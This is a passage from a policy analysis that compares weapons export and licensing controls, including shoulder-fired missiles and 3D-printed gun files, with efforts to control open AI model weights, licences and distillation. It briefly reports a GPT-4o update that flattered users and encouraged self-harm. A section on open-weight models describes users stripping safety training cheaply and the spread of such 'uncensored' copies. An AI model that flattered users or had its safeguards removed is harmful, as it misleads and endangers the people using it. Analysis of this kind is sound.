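Technical difficulty is the survey's main explanation. Developing a guided missile takes years and costs a great deal, and a country that captures or buys one can't easily work out how to build another. A rifle is much simpler, and most of the knowledge needed to make one is old. This accounts well for the lack of copies by countries that had only the missile itself. It doesn't account for the Soviet licensees, which included North Korea, hardly a rich country. Once Moscow had supplied the know-how, building the missile was no longer too difficult for them. (Model weights are an awkward fit here, because having the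 finished files is already enough to copy them.)

The small number of suppliers also helped, because five governments, counting Russia, can watch one another and agree on common limits more easily than the hundreds of companies that make small arms can. But there are few suppliers largely because the missiles are hard to design, so the two causes overlap.

It is also unclear whether the American and European licences were stronger than the Soviet ones. Soviet licensees kept producing missiles after the alliance behind their licences collapsed. NATO survived, so its members making Stingers had little reason to break with Washington. Their good record may show only that their licences had not yet been tested in the same way.

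Wassenaar members first agreed on formal export criteria for shoulder-fired missiles in 2000 and strengthened them in December 2003. Under the stronger version, members may supply the missiles only to governments or their authorised agents, and licensed production counts as an export. The OSCE adopted almost the same text in 2004. Asia-Pacific governments agreed in 2003 that licensees must protect the technology against theft and unauthorised transfer. The survey's count ended in August 2006, and most of the production it covers took place under much older agreements. The 2003 rules can hardly have produced that pattern, though they may have helped preserve it.

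Governments agreed so quickly because they shared a fear of attacks on airliners. In November 2002, attackers in Kenya fired two Soviet-designed missiles at an Israeli airliner taking off from Mombasa and narrowly missed. Every government with an airline, including Russia's and America's, could imagine a similar attack on its own planes. Rifles kill far more people, but they rarely threaten the governments that export them. Shoulder-fired missiles also have no lawful civilian market, so strict rules did not have to accommodate hunters, sports shooters or gun shops.

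The difficulty of making the missiles was probably the most important of these causes. It kept the number of possible suppliers low for decades, so the other controls had to cover only a handful of factories. Alarm about the missiles mattered more for the rules that followed.

Small Arms Survey proposed the missile agreements as a model for licensed production of all weapons. Their treatment of licensed production as an export would transfer easily, because it doesn't depend on how hard the weapon is to make. The results would probably be weaker for rifles, since a country that is refused a rifle licence has many other suppliers and a fair chance of designing its own.

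### The missiles Libya already had

Controls on know-how do not affect missiles that suppliers have already delivered. Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya bought its missiles in bulk, mostly from the Soviet bloc in the 1970s and 1980s, so it never had to make its own. When the government fell in 2011, fighters and looters emptied many of its arms depots.

Andrew Shapiro, a US assistant secretary of state, said in early 2012 that Libya had held about 20,000 shoulder-fired missiles and that recovery teams had secured around 5,000 missiles and components. NATO air strikes had destroyed many of the others and Libyan militias were holding some, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many missiles were on the black market. But UN investigators later found Libyan missiles in several other countries, including Mali and Chad.

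A rule that allowed transfers only to governments would not have stopped the original sales, since Gaddafi's was a recognised government. The 2003 Wassenaar rules also require exporters to consider how well a buyer can guard its stocks, and recommend storing missiles and launching mechanisms separately where the design allows, so that a thief would have to steal both. These are sensible precautions against burglary or a corrupt storekeeper, but they help much less when the state that employs the guards collapses.

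The damage was limited in part because the looters could not manufacture more missiles, so each one that recovery teams destroyed permanently reduced the total. The missiles also need special batteries that are hard to replace, and their parts deteriorate in poor storage, so they are unlikely to last as long as Kalashnikovs.

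## Gun files on the internet: controlling a design that is itself a file

Anyone can copy a file for printing guns in seconds at almost no cost, whereas the looters in Libya couldn't make more of the missiles they took. A 3D printer builds an object from a digital model, and a gun file contains the model for a gun or one of its parts. Someone with the file, a printer and suitable material doesn't need a factory or the designer's help to make it.

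Gun design files are the small-arms case closest to model weights. In both cases, governments are trying to control a file that people can copy exactly but need equipment to use.

### From the first files to the 2018 settlement

In 2012 and 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for firearm components and for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. In 2013 the State Department made the company take down its files and told it to get approval before posting any more, according to *Fired Up Over Firearms*, a 2018 briefing from CSIS, a Washington research centre.

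The department relied on export law. Its munitions list covered weapons and the technical data for making them, and sending such data to foreigners required a licence. People in any country can open a public website, so posting a file counted as exporting it, even if the company meant it for Americans.

Defense Distributed submitted several sets of files but never received approval. In 2015 it sued, claiming that the requirement violated its rights to free speech, to bear arms and to due process. It asked the courts to suspend the requirement while the case continued, but lost in the district court in 2015 and on appeal in 2016. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in early 2018. These rulings concerned only the request for a suspension, so the free-speech claim was still undecided.

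The government was therefore ahead in the case when it decided to settle. The Trump administration moved to dismiss the case, then opened settlement talks about three weeks later. Under the settlement of 29 June 2018, it exempted the files the company had submitted, but other gun files still needed approval. It also paid $39,000 in legal costs.

CSIS suggests that the government may have feared a broad ruling for the company, because prosecutors also use the same export law against industrial espionage. But it also calls the timing curious, because no court had yet ruled against the government. State attorneys general then persuaded a court to block the release planned for 1 August.

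### The 2020 rule and its exception for gun files

In January 2020 the government moved many firearms from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's. The move created a problem that CSIS had noticed in 2018. Commerce's rules exempt most technology that is already public, so anyone could have posted a gun file and then argued that it was no longer controlled because it was public.

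Commerce dealt with this by adding a paragraph, 734.7(c), to its export regulations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software normally falls outside the regulations once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. Paragraph (c) makes an exception for a file that meets three conditions:

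- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment.
- The equipment can use it to produce a complete firearm, frame or receiver.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over the transfer. On 6 March 2020 a federal court in Washington state ordered the State Department to keep its existing controls on the files. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 27 April 2021. The Commerce Department took control of the files on 26 May, according to its Federal Register notice, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles*. Although the states had lost, the files still needed a licence, which Commerce now issued.

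The new control was severe on paper. The law-firm site International Trade Insights reports that Commerce adopted a policy of denying licences for these files and allowed no exceptions. The rule also applied to files posted before it took effect and to copies that others reposted. Commerce would treat a posting as a worldwide release unless the person posting it knew that every downloader was in the United States or Canada and was a national of one of them.

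The rule in section 734.7(c) has survived a later loosening of firearms controls. In its *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the export regulations, withdrew most of a stricter rule from 2024. The revision did not change section 734.7, and paragraph (c) was still in force in August 2026. This is consistent with the agency's stated aim of returning to the controls in place at the end of the first Trump administration, which had introduced the paragraph.

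### What the readiness test leaves out

The regulation doesn't explain why readiness is the test. One likely reason is that books, patents and magazines have long described how guns work, so a rule against all such information would have been very broad. A file that a machine can use directly replaces much of the skill that a reader of a book would need, so the test focuses on the files that most increase the number of people able to make a gun.

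But the line is less clear than it looks. Computer-aided manufacturing files are ready for a machine, but computer-aided design files describe an object and must be converted first. A literal reading of the paragraph would let someone post the design file and leave the conversion to the user. Commerce's guidance, however, also covers design files that software can convert with "no or minimal additional information or manipulation". What counts as minimal depends on the software, so the rule may cover more files as conversion gets easier.

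The paragraph still does not cover files for magazines or most other separate parts, or written explanations that no machine can use. It also applies only to internet posting, so on a plain reading the same file in a public library would count as published and escape control. Because this is export law, it does not prohibit Americans from giving each other files inside the United States or from printing guns at home.

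### Whether the files stayed available

According to the company's request for a Supreme Court hearing, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), material released in 2012–2013 and briefly in 2018 was downloaded millions of times. That figure comes from the company's lawyers, and the material included diagrams and legal information as well as gun files. Even if only a small share of the downloads were usable gun files, the takedowns came far too late to recover them.

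The company itself has been easier to control. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files for residents to use, and it complied. It then spent several months mailing customers the files on USB drives and memory cards.

Defense Distributed began distributing gun files online again in 2020, with a screening system that refuses people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. Judge Krause (2026) describes the system in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, an opinion for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state.

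The controls succeeded in making Defense Distributed, which once gave its files to anyone, check who is requesting them. They work on the company because it has a known address and can be sued. An anonymous person who reposts a file from 2013 also needs a licence under Commerce's rule, but is much less likely to apply for one.

The number of guns people have printed is much harder to estimate. One person may download hundreds of files and print nothing, while another may print the same gun repeatedly or get the file from a friend. The federal tracing figures for ghost guns also include guns made from kits, so they give only an upper limit, probably a very loose one, on the number of printed guns traced each year.

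Prosecutions would be a poor measure too, because a prosecutor can often charge someone with possessing an illegal gun without establishing which file it came from, and a printed gun that police never find produces no case. A useful count would require police to record how each unmarked gun was made.

### New Jersey's law and other control points

In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, or to give the files to an unlicensed person in the state. The law fills several of the gaps in the federal rule.

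| | Federal export rule | New Jersey law |
|---|---|---|
| Files covered | Ready for a machine to use | Digital models that "may be used to program" a 3D printer |
| What the file makes | A complete firearm, frame or receiver | Also magazines and other components |
| How people share it | Posting on the internet | Any means, including by post |
| Recipients | Assumed to be worldwide | People in New Jersey without a manufacturer's licence |
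| Printing the gun | Not covered | A crime without a licence |

Other states have also passed or proposed laws on 3D-printed guns, though their approaches differ, according to Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*. Everytown, a gun-control group, supported New Jersey in the case. A state can try to control the file, the website that hosts it, the printer or the finished gun.

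Printers attract regulators because identifiable companies sell them. A rule could require each machine to recognise gun parts and refuse to print them. But many gun parts look like ordinary mechanical components, so the check would either miss some or block harmless objects. Printers already in homes and workshops would also lack the check.

Hosting sites can remove gun files they know about, but removing them doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and the same is true of model weights.

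A ban on possessing an unmarked gun applies wherever the design came from, so it can still be enforced after the file has spread, though police usually have to find the gun first. Such a ban also has a legal advantage because it regulates what people make and keep. Limits on publishing designs raise a free-speech problem that US courts still haven't settled.

### Whether gun files are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and since the 1990s courts have disagreed about how far it covers computer code. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit sided with a professor who needed an export licence to publish encryption code. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people can read, to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the decision, so it isn't binding.

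In 2000 the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. In its view, what the code does matters later, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate it.

The Second Circuit took a middle position in a 2001 case about software for unlocking DVDs. It accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through code, but upheld the law against distributing the software because the law was aimed at what the code did. A publisher can therefore still lose when a court treats code as speech.

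The Third Circuit was stricter when it ruled on New Jersey's law on 12 February 2026. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses something. It said judges should consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. Krause borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of robbing a bank, which isn't speech even though it is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery.

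Defense Distributed argues that its files, like blueprints, convey technical, scientific, artistic and political information and don't make anything by themselves, since the user still needs software, a machine, materials and some judgement. This shows that a file isn't a gun, but it doesn't settle whether the file is speech, because instructions written for a machine can be purely functional even if a person has to load them.

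The bank-robbery comparison is also inexact. A robbery harms someone directly, but a gun file leads to harm only if somebody prints a gun and misuses it. Some users may also want to study or alter a design without printing it.

The court dismissed the case without deciding which description fits the files, because the company's complaint listed file formats but did not explain what was in the files or how people used them. The company had turned down an earlier chance to add those details. Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), from the company's co-plaintiff, criticized the dismissal as resting largely on technicalities. That criticism has some merit, and it also means that Everytown's headline about "no constitutional barrier" overstates the court's holding.

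Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as partly good news for technology companies, because the court confirmed that some code can qualify for protection.

The court refused to rehear the case in April, and in August the company asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement with the Sixth Circuit. In September the Supreme Court directed New Jersey's attorney general to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights site. The request doesn't mean that the Court has agreed to hear the case.

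The courts disagree in practice mainly about who has to prove what. Blackman and Flores argue that under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the allegations already made would be enough for the First Amendment to apply, and the government would then have to justify its law. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the publisher first has to show that its use of the files is expressive. A small publisher might give up at that stage, even with a good claim.

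### Whether model weights are speech

The same dispute has already begun over model weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that humans use source code to express ideas to each other, but weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. People can't learn what the developer thinks by reading billions of numbers, so on this view weights are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, than source code.

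In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), the Abundance Institute told the US government that the First Amendment limits its power to restrict the publication of open models. An essay published by Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws survive that test, though the essay accepts that governments can still regulate AI systems.

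The argument from expressive activity seems weaker for weights than for the text a model produces. A printing press also produces expression, but that doesn't make its parts speech. Still, researchers do publish weights so that others can check a result or study how a model works. Under the Third Circuit's test, a university group sharing a small model with its paper would probably have a better claim than a company releasing a product, even if the files were of the same kind. A rule covering all weights could therefore be lawful for some publishers and not for others.

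Licensing raises a further problem because the government would decide in advance what people may publish, and US courts are especially suspicious of such prior restraints. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines how a licensing system for AI models might survive a court challenge. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised the project, and its web page describes the paper as a starting point.

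Mark thinks courts probably protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, which engineers write and discuss, but are less likely to protect the weights. If weights are speech, a licensing system that restricts them would normally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court. The government would also have to justify each refusal. A system that regulated release without regard to content could face less strict review in court, but safety tests often examine what a model writes, which makes it harder to argue that the system disregards content.

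The paper's most useful precedent for regulators is a 2010 Supreme Court case about a group that wanted to train designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution. The Court upheld a ban on the training without requiring proof that the organisations were about to attack the United States. Mark argues that similar reasoning could support limits on releasing a model that would help people make biological weapons, but that the more abstract danger of losing control of an AI system might not persuade a court. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the 2010 case involved help for named terrorist groups, whereas an open release goes to everyone, and most people who download the model have lawful uses for it.

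Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that, because it is unclear whether weights are speech, any system that licenses them should include First Amendment protections from the start. This seems sensible, because a system with prompt decisions and appeals is more likely to survive if a court later rules that weights are speech. It would also be fairer to developers even if the court rules that they are not.

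The drawback is that regulators would have to prepare evidence against a particular model quickly, when its danger may still be uncertain. They could hardly copy the blanket policy of denial that Commerce adopted for gun files, and that policy might be vulnerable if the Supreme Court decided that the First Amendment covers the files.

Even a regulator with good evidence may find the law hard to use. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A legal victory may also come too late to matter. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject.

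## Open-weight models: licence terms, derivative models and unauthorised copies

Meta's experience with its language model LLaMA in early 2023 was much like the State Department's with gun files. In February Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later someone posted the weights publicly through BitTorrent, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop copies from spreading. The leak probably began with an approved recipient, which would make it closer to diversion than to theft. In July Meta published the next version openly and let most businesses use it.

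Developers of open-weight models attach a licence to the files but don't try to restrict who gets them. A rifle designer who licenses a foreign factory has negotiated with it and knows where it is, while a developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded a model.

### What the licences require

The MIT licence, a short software licence in use for decades, lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash both use it. Other Chinese developers have added commercial conditions. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu, compares these conditions in detail.

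| Model | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT licence |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0, another permissive software licence |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | Separate agreement for companies that host models or sell coding and office assistants, if total revenue exceeds $50 million |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for companies that host models, if total revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
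| MiniMax M3 | Display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company; separate permission if the product earns over $20 million a year |
| MiniMax H3 (video) | No use in the United States, the EU, Britain or South Korea without separate permission |

These thresholds cover different revenue. Under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, the limit applies to the revenue of the whole corporate group, and a hosting company above it "must enter into a separate agreement" before any commercial use. A start-up that earned $19 million a year entirely from hosting Kimi would not need an agreement, while a large cloud company would need one before earning anything from the model. The K3 licence exempts companies that use the model internally. MiniMax's M3 licence counts only the revenue of the product that uses the model.

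The blog Interconnected calls K3's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. That doesn't seem to be true in China, where the largest independent hosting company, SiliconFlow, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, according to Huxiu. The clause mainly affects the cloud businesses of large groups there, such as Alibaba and Baidu.

Competition also limits how strict a developer can be. MiniMax banned all unauthorised commercial use of one model in April 2026, then relaxed the terms for its successor two months later. A user who dislikes a licence can often switch to a similar model under MIT terms, much as a buyer can look for another rifle supplier if Germany refuses them.

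The video model's territorial limits look most like the clauses in a rifle production licence, but MiniMax set them to protect itself from liability, whereas the Soviet export clauses were meant to control where the weapons went. MiniMax told users that it had excluded the United States because Hollywood studios were suing it over generated video, and the other places because their regulations were still changing.

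Other licences do try to prevent harm by banning particular uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which analysed models on Hugging Face, found that licences with an acceptable-use policy were taking a growing share of downloads from fully open ones.

### Who can enforce them

Only the developer, or whoever else owns the rights, can normally enforce a model's licence. Someone harmed by a use the licence bans would have to rely on other laws. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) points out that US courts have treated the conditions of open-source software licences as enforceable under copyright. But it is unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, because their values are set by a training process rather than written by a person. If copyright doesn't protect them, a developer would have to rely on contract law, which may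 not reach someone who got the files from a third party.

No court appears to have ruled yet on a breach of an open-weight licence, but the commercial terms have had some effect. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed that it had a commercial agreement with Moonshot, and in August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. People who spoke to Reuters said Moonshot was asking for up to 30 per cent of the revenue from hosting K3. Huxiu found no published accounts that showed significant income from such deals, and concluded that the licences had so far mainly led large companies to negotiate.

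Bans on harmful uses are much harder to enforce. A cloud company advertises the models it hosts, has a legal department and wants early access to the next version. Someone who uses a model for fraud on a private computer does so secretly and has no relationship with the developer to protect. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), a paper on use-restricting licences, describes the tools for detecting breaches as "severely lacking". Developers can therefore best enforce the licence terms about money, as with Russia's campaign over Kalashnikov royalties.

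### How terms get lost between a model and its descendants

Most derivative models are public. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, and researchers have used these labels to draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models. One family, which began with an IBM model, had 146 derivatives over five generations.

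Parent and child models had different licences in 15 per cent of the 320,065 cases compared, or roughly 48,000. Most of the changes were to less restrictive terms. Models under Google's Gemma licence, for instance, often had children under MIT or Apache licences. The Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, so an uploader who simply relabels one as MIT has probably broken it. Other changes, such as from MIT to Apache, may be harmless if the uploader keeps the original notice.

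Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal action. Carelessness would produce a similar pattern. Model documentation also shrank by about half from parent to child, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had automatically generated documentation. Uploaders who don't write their own documentation may not read licences either. The study relies on uploaders to declare the parent model, so it leaves out anyone who wanted to hide it.

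Licence restrictions can also be lost when developers build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) took 9,112 popular models and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that used them, keeping the 136,375 projects whose code loaded at least one of the models. In 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and a project, they judged that the project's licence conflicted with the model's, nearly always because it dropped a restriction. Only 0.4 per cent of projects kept the terms of a licence written specifically for AI models.

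The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. In the same data, the rate was 3.2 per cent under the European Union's compatibility rules for software licences and 1.1 per cent under the rules from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues fairly argue that these older rules overlook restrictions particular to AI licences. But a programmer who puts an MIT licence on a project may mean it to cover only the project's own code. Many projects also fetch the weights from Hugging Face, where the original terms are still displayed, rather than including a copy. The study is good evidence that use restrictions rarely appear in the applications built on a model, but weaker evidence that a third of these links are unlawful.

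Developers often fail to meet even the light conditions of permissive licences. In a 2026 audit of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache or similar, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. Among applications using models that did include the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 per cent kept the notice. This is probably neglect, since nobody gains much by dropping a few lines of credit. It still matters for control, because those lines are the easiest evidence of where a model came from.

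### Models with their safeguards removed

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Once the weights are public, a user can remove this training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts the computing cost at a few hundred dollars. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues think that enough effort can undo the safeguards of any open model, so developers can at best increase the effort required.

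A company that keeps its model's weights private can correct a mistake after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because users run their own copies.

The best count of altered models comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for terms that people use to advertise models without safeguards, and had an AI model classify the 17,727 results. It found 3,471 original models from January 2024 to early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other users had published another 8,164 compressed copies of these, or 2.4 for each original. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November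 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

These are counts of web pages, and several pages may hold the same weights. Together with merged models and harmful data sets, they total 12,360, less than 1 per cent of what Hugging Face hosted in mid-2025. However, a keyword search finds only publicly hosted models whose makers advertise the change.

Takedowns achieve little because most people who republish models without safeguards did not remove the safeguards themselves. If Hugging Face deletes the original upload, copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. Others made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models.

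10a Labs found that three accounts produced 52 per cent of these copies, and one of them, responsible for 11 per cent, has since disappeared from the site. Hugging Face could therefore slow the supply of easily usable copies by acting against a handful of accounts, at least until others replaced them. It would first have to decide which copies are objectionable. Of 1,643 applications that used such models, the researchers classed 25 per cent as clearly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

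Altered models also weaken the case for testing before release. *MAIAM* argues that a developer tests one version, and nobody tests its descendants before people use them. Developers can partly address this by testing a version they have deliberately trained to cause harm. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, then judged that releasing the model would not add substantially to the danger from existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that no outsider oversaw that decision, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment. However, such a test can only use the methods known at the time,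 and the weights will still be available when people find better ones.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells an AI tool for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026), Cursor presented it as a much cheaper competitor to leading closed models. Cursor did not mention that it had started from somebody else's model, and the resulting dispute ended within a few days.

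A developer then found the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5", and posted it online. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot. Yulun Du, who runs the early stage of model training at Moonshot, replied that his team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a model to process. According to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, he wrote that it was "identical to our Kimi tokenizer" and publicly asked why Cursor was neither respecting the licence nor paying. A matching tokenizer suggests that two models share an origin but doesn't prove it, because a company can reuse a tokenizer without the weights. There are stronger tests.

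The licence gave Du grounds for complaint. Moonshot AI licenses Kimi K2, an earlier version, under the MIT licence with one added condition. Any product that uses the model or a derivative must "prominently display" the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. According to the blog WhyOps, K2.5 had the same revenue threshold, and Cursor's revenue was about eight times that amount.

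Cursor soon confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention it "a miss". According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. That share does not affect the licence, which covers derivatives regardless of how much work went into them.

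By then Moonshot had changed its position. On 20 March its official account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through a hosting firm, Fireworks, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the statement. Moonshot's employees deleted their accusations. In *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, deepakness describes speculation that Cursor had paid for a licence only after the posts spread. The simpler explanation is that the staff who complained didn't know about the arrangement with Fireworks.

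Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Cursor broke the licence, because the agreement with Fireworks may have waived the display requirement and its terms aren't public. Outsiders faced the same problem with Turkish exports of Heckler & Koch weapons, when the German government would not say which sales it had approved. Cursor gave credit after the disclosure and kept its product on the market.

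The discovery also owed a lot to luck, since users might not have noticed if Cursor had given the model a different internal name. Four months later, Moonshot made its terms stricter for K3 and, as Willison noticed, stopped calling them a "modified MIT" licence. It is unclear whether the new clause would have applied to Cursor, because it covers companies that host models for others.

### Distillation and reverse engineering

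Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a company learn from a model whose weights it can't download. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute in 2026 was about companies that distilled their competitors' models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*.

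More accusations followed. In June Anthropic wrote in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had run the largest such campaign it knew of. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the letter for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of the industry research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and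 Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called the US advisory groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

This reply is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is "widely used and legitimate". But the reply doesn't address the more serious part of the allegation, the fraudulent accounts. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, describes the wider argument as being about where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Reverse engineering in the arms trade raises a similar question. Taking apart a lawfully bought rifle to learn from it isn't normally an offence, but using false papers to get the rifle may be.

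The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the accused companies learned. DeepSeek's 150,000 were under 1 per cent of the total, but a small set of well-chosen questions might teach a company more than millions of routine ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI. If it is very important, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) says it could undercut US limits on chip sales to China, because developers there could build on American training instead of doing all of it themselves.

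Distillation should be easier to stop than the copying of rifles in one respect. An engineer can study a single rifle for years without its maker knowing, but someone distilling a closed model has to keep sending questions to a provider that can watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks that direct campaigns may be fairly simple to block, but that preventing a company from buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder. Those conversations would look like ordinary customer use to the provider.

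Moonshot has been on both sides of these disputes. Anthropic accused it of copying by distillation in February, and in March Moonshot staff accused Cursor of using Kimi without permission. If Anthropic's claims are true and the results went into Kimi's published weights, some of what Moonshot licenses to others came from a company that never agreed to share it. China's arms makers were in a similar position when they copied a Soviet rifle and then licensed their version to Bangladesh.

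### The benefits of open release

Supporters of open weights make three main claims: outsiders can inspect the models, users can run them on their own machines, and many more people can afford to build on them. The first claim has good support. Researchers can study a model's internal workings only if they have its weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. Such research can also help attackers, who, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, may use an open model to look for weaknesses that similar closed models share.

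Local control matters most where data are sensitive. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Untangling AI Openness* cites a study of complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital, in which Meta's open Llama 3.1 suggested possible diagnoses about as well as leading closed models. A hospital can run such a model without sending patient records to an outside company. The developer cannot withdraw the model once it is released, which makes a dangerous release irreversible but also lets a hospital keep using the same version for years.

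Open models widen access unevenly. Özcan and colleagues argue that they give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they could not otherwise get. This argument is most convincing for small models that run on a laptop. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) puts the minimum cost of running it at about 2 million yuan. Most people can use a model of that size only through a hosting company, which then has many of the powers of a closed provider. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of its entries were in the size range that suits consumer hardware, so small models also account for much of the trade in stripped-down versions.

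Developers have their own reasons to publish weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could.

Chip and cloud companies also gain, because they supply those machines. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among 25 organisations that published a letter on 24 July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open weights too early. By 28 July it had 133 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Hospitals and researchers still benefit from open weights, but the companies' commercial interest is a reason not to treat the number of signatures as a measure of expert opinion on the risks.

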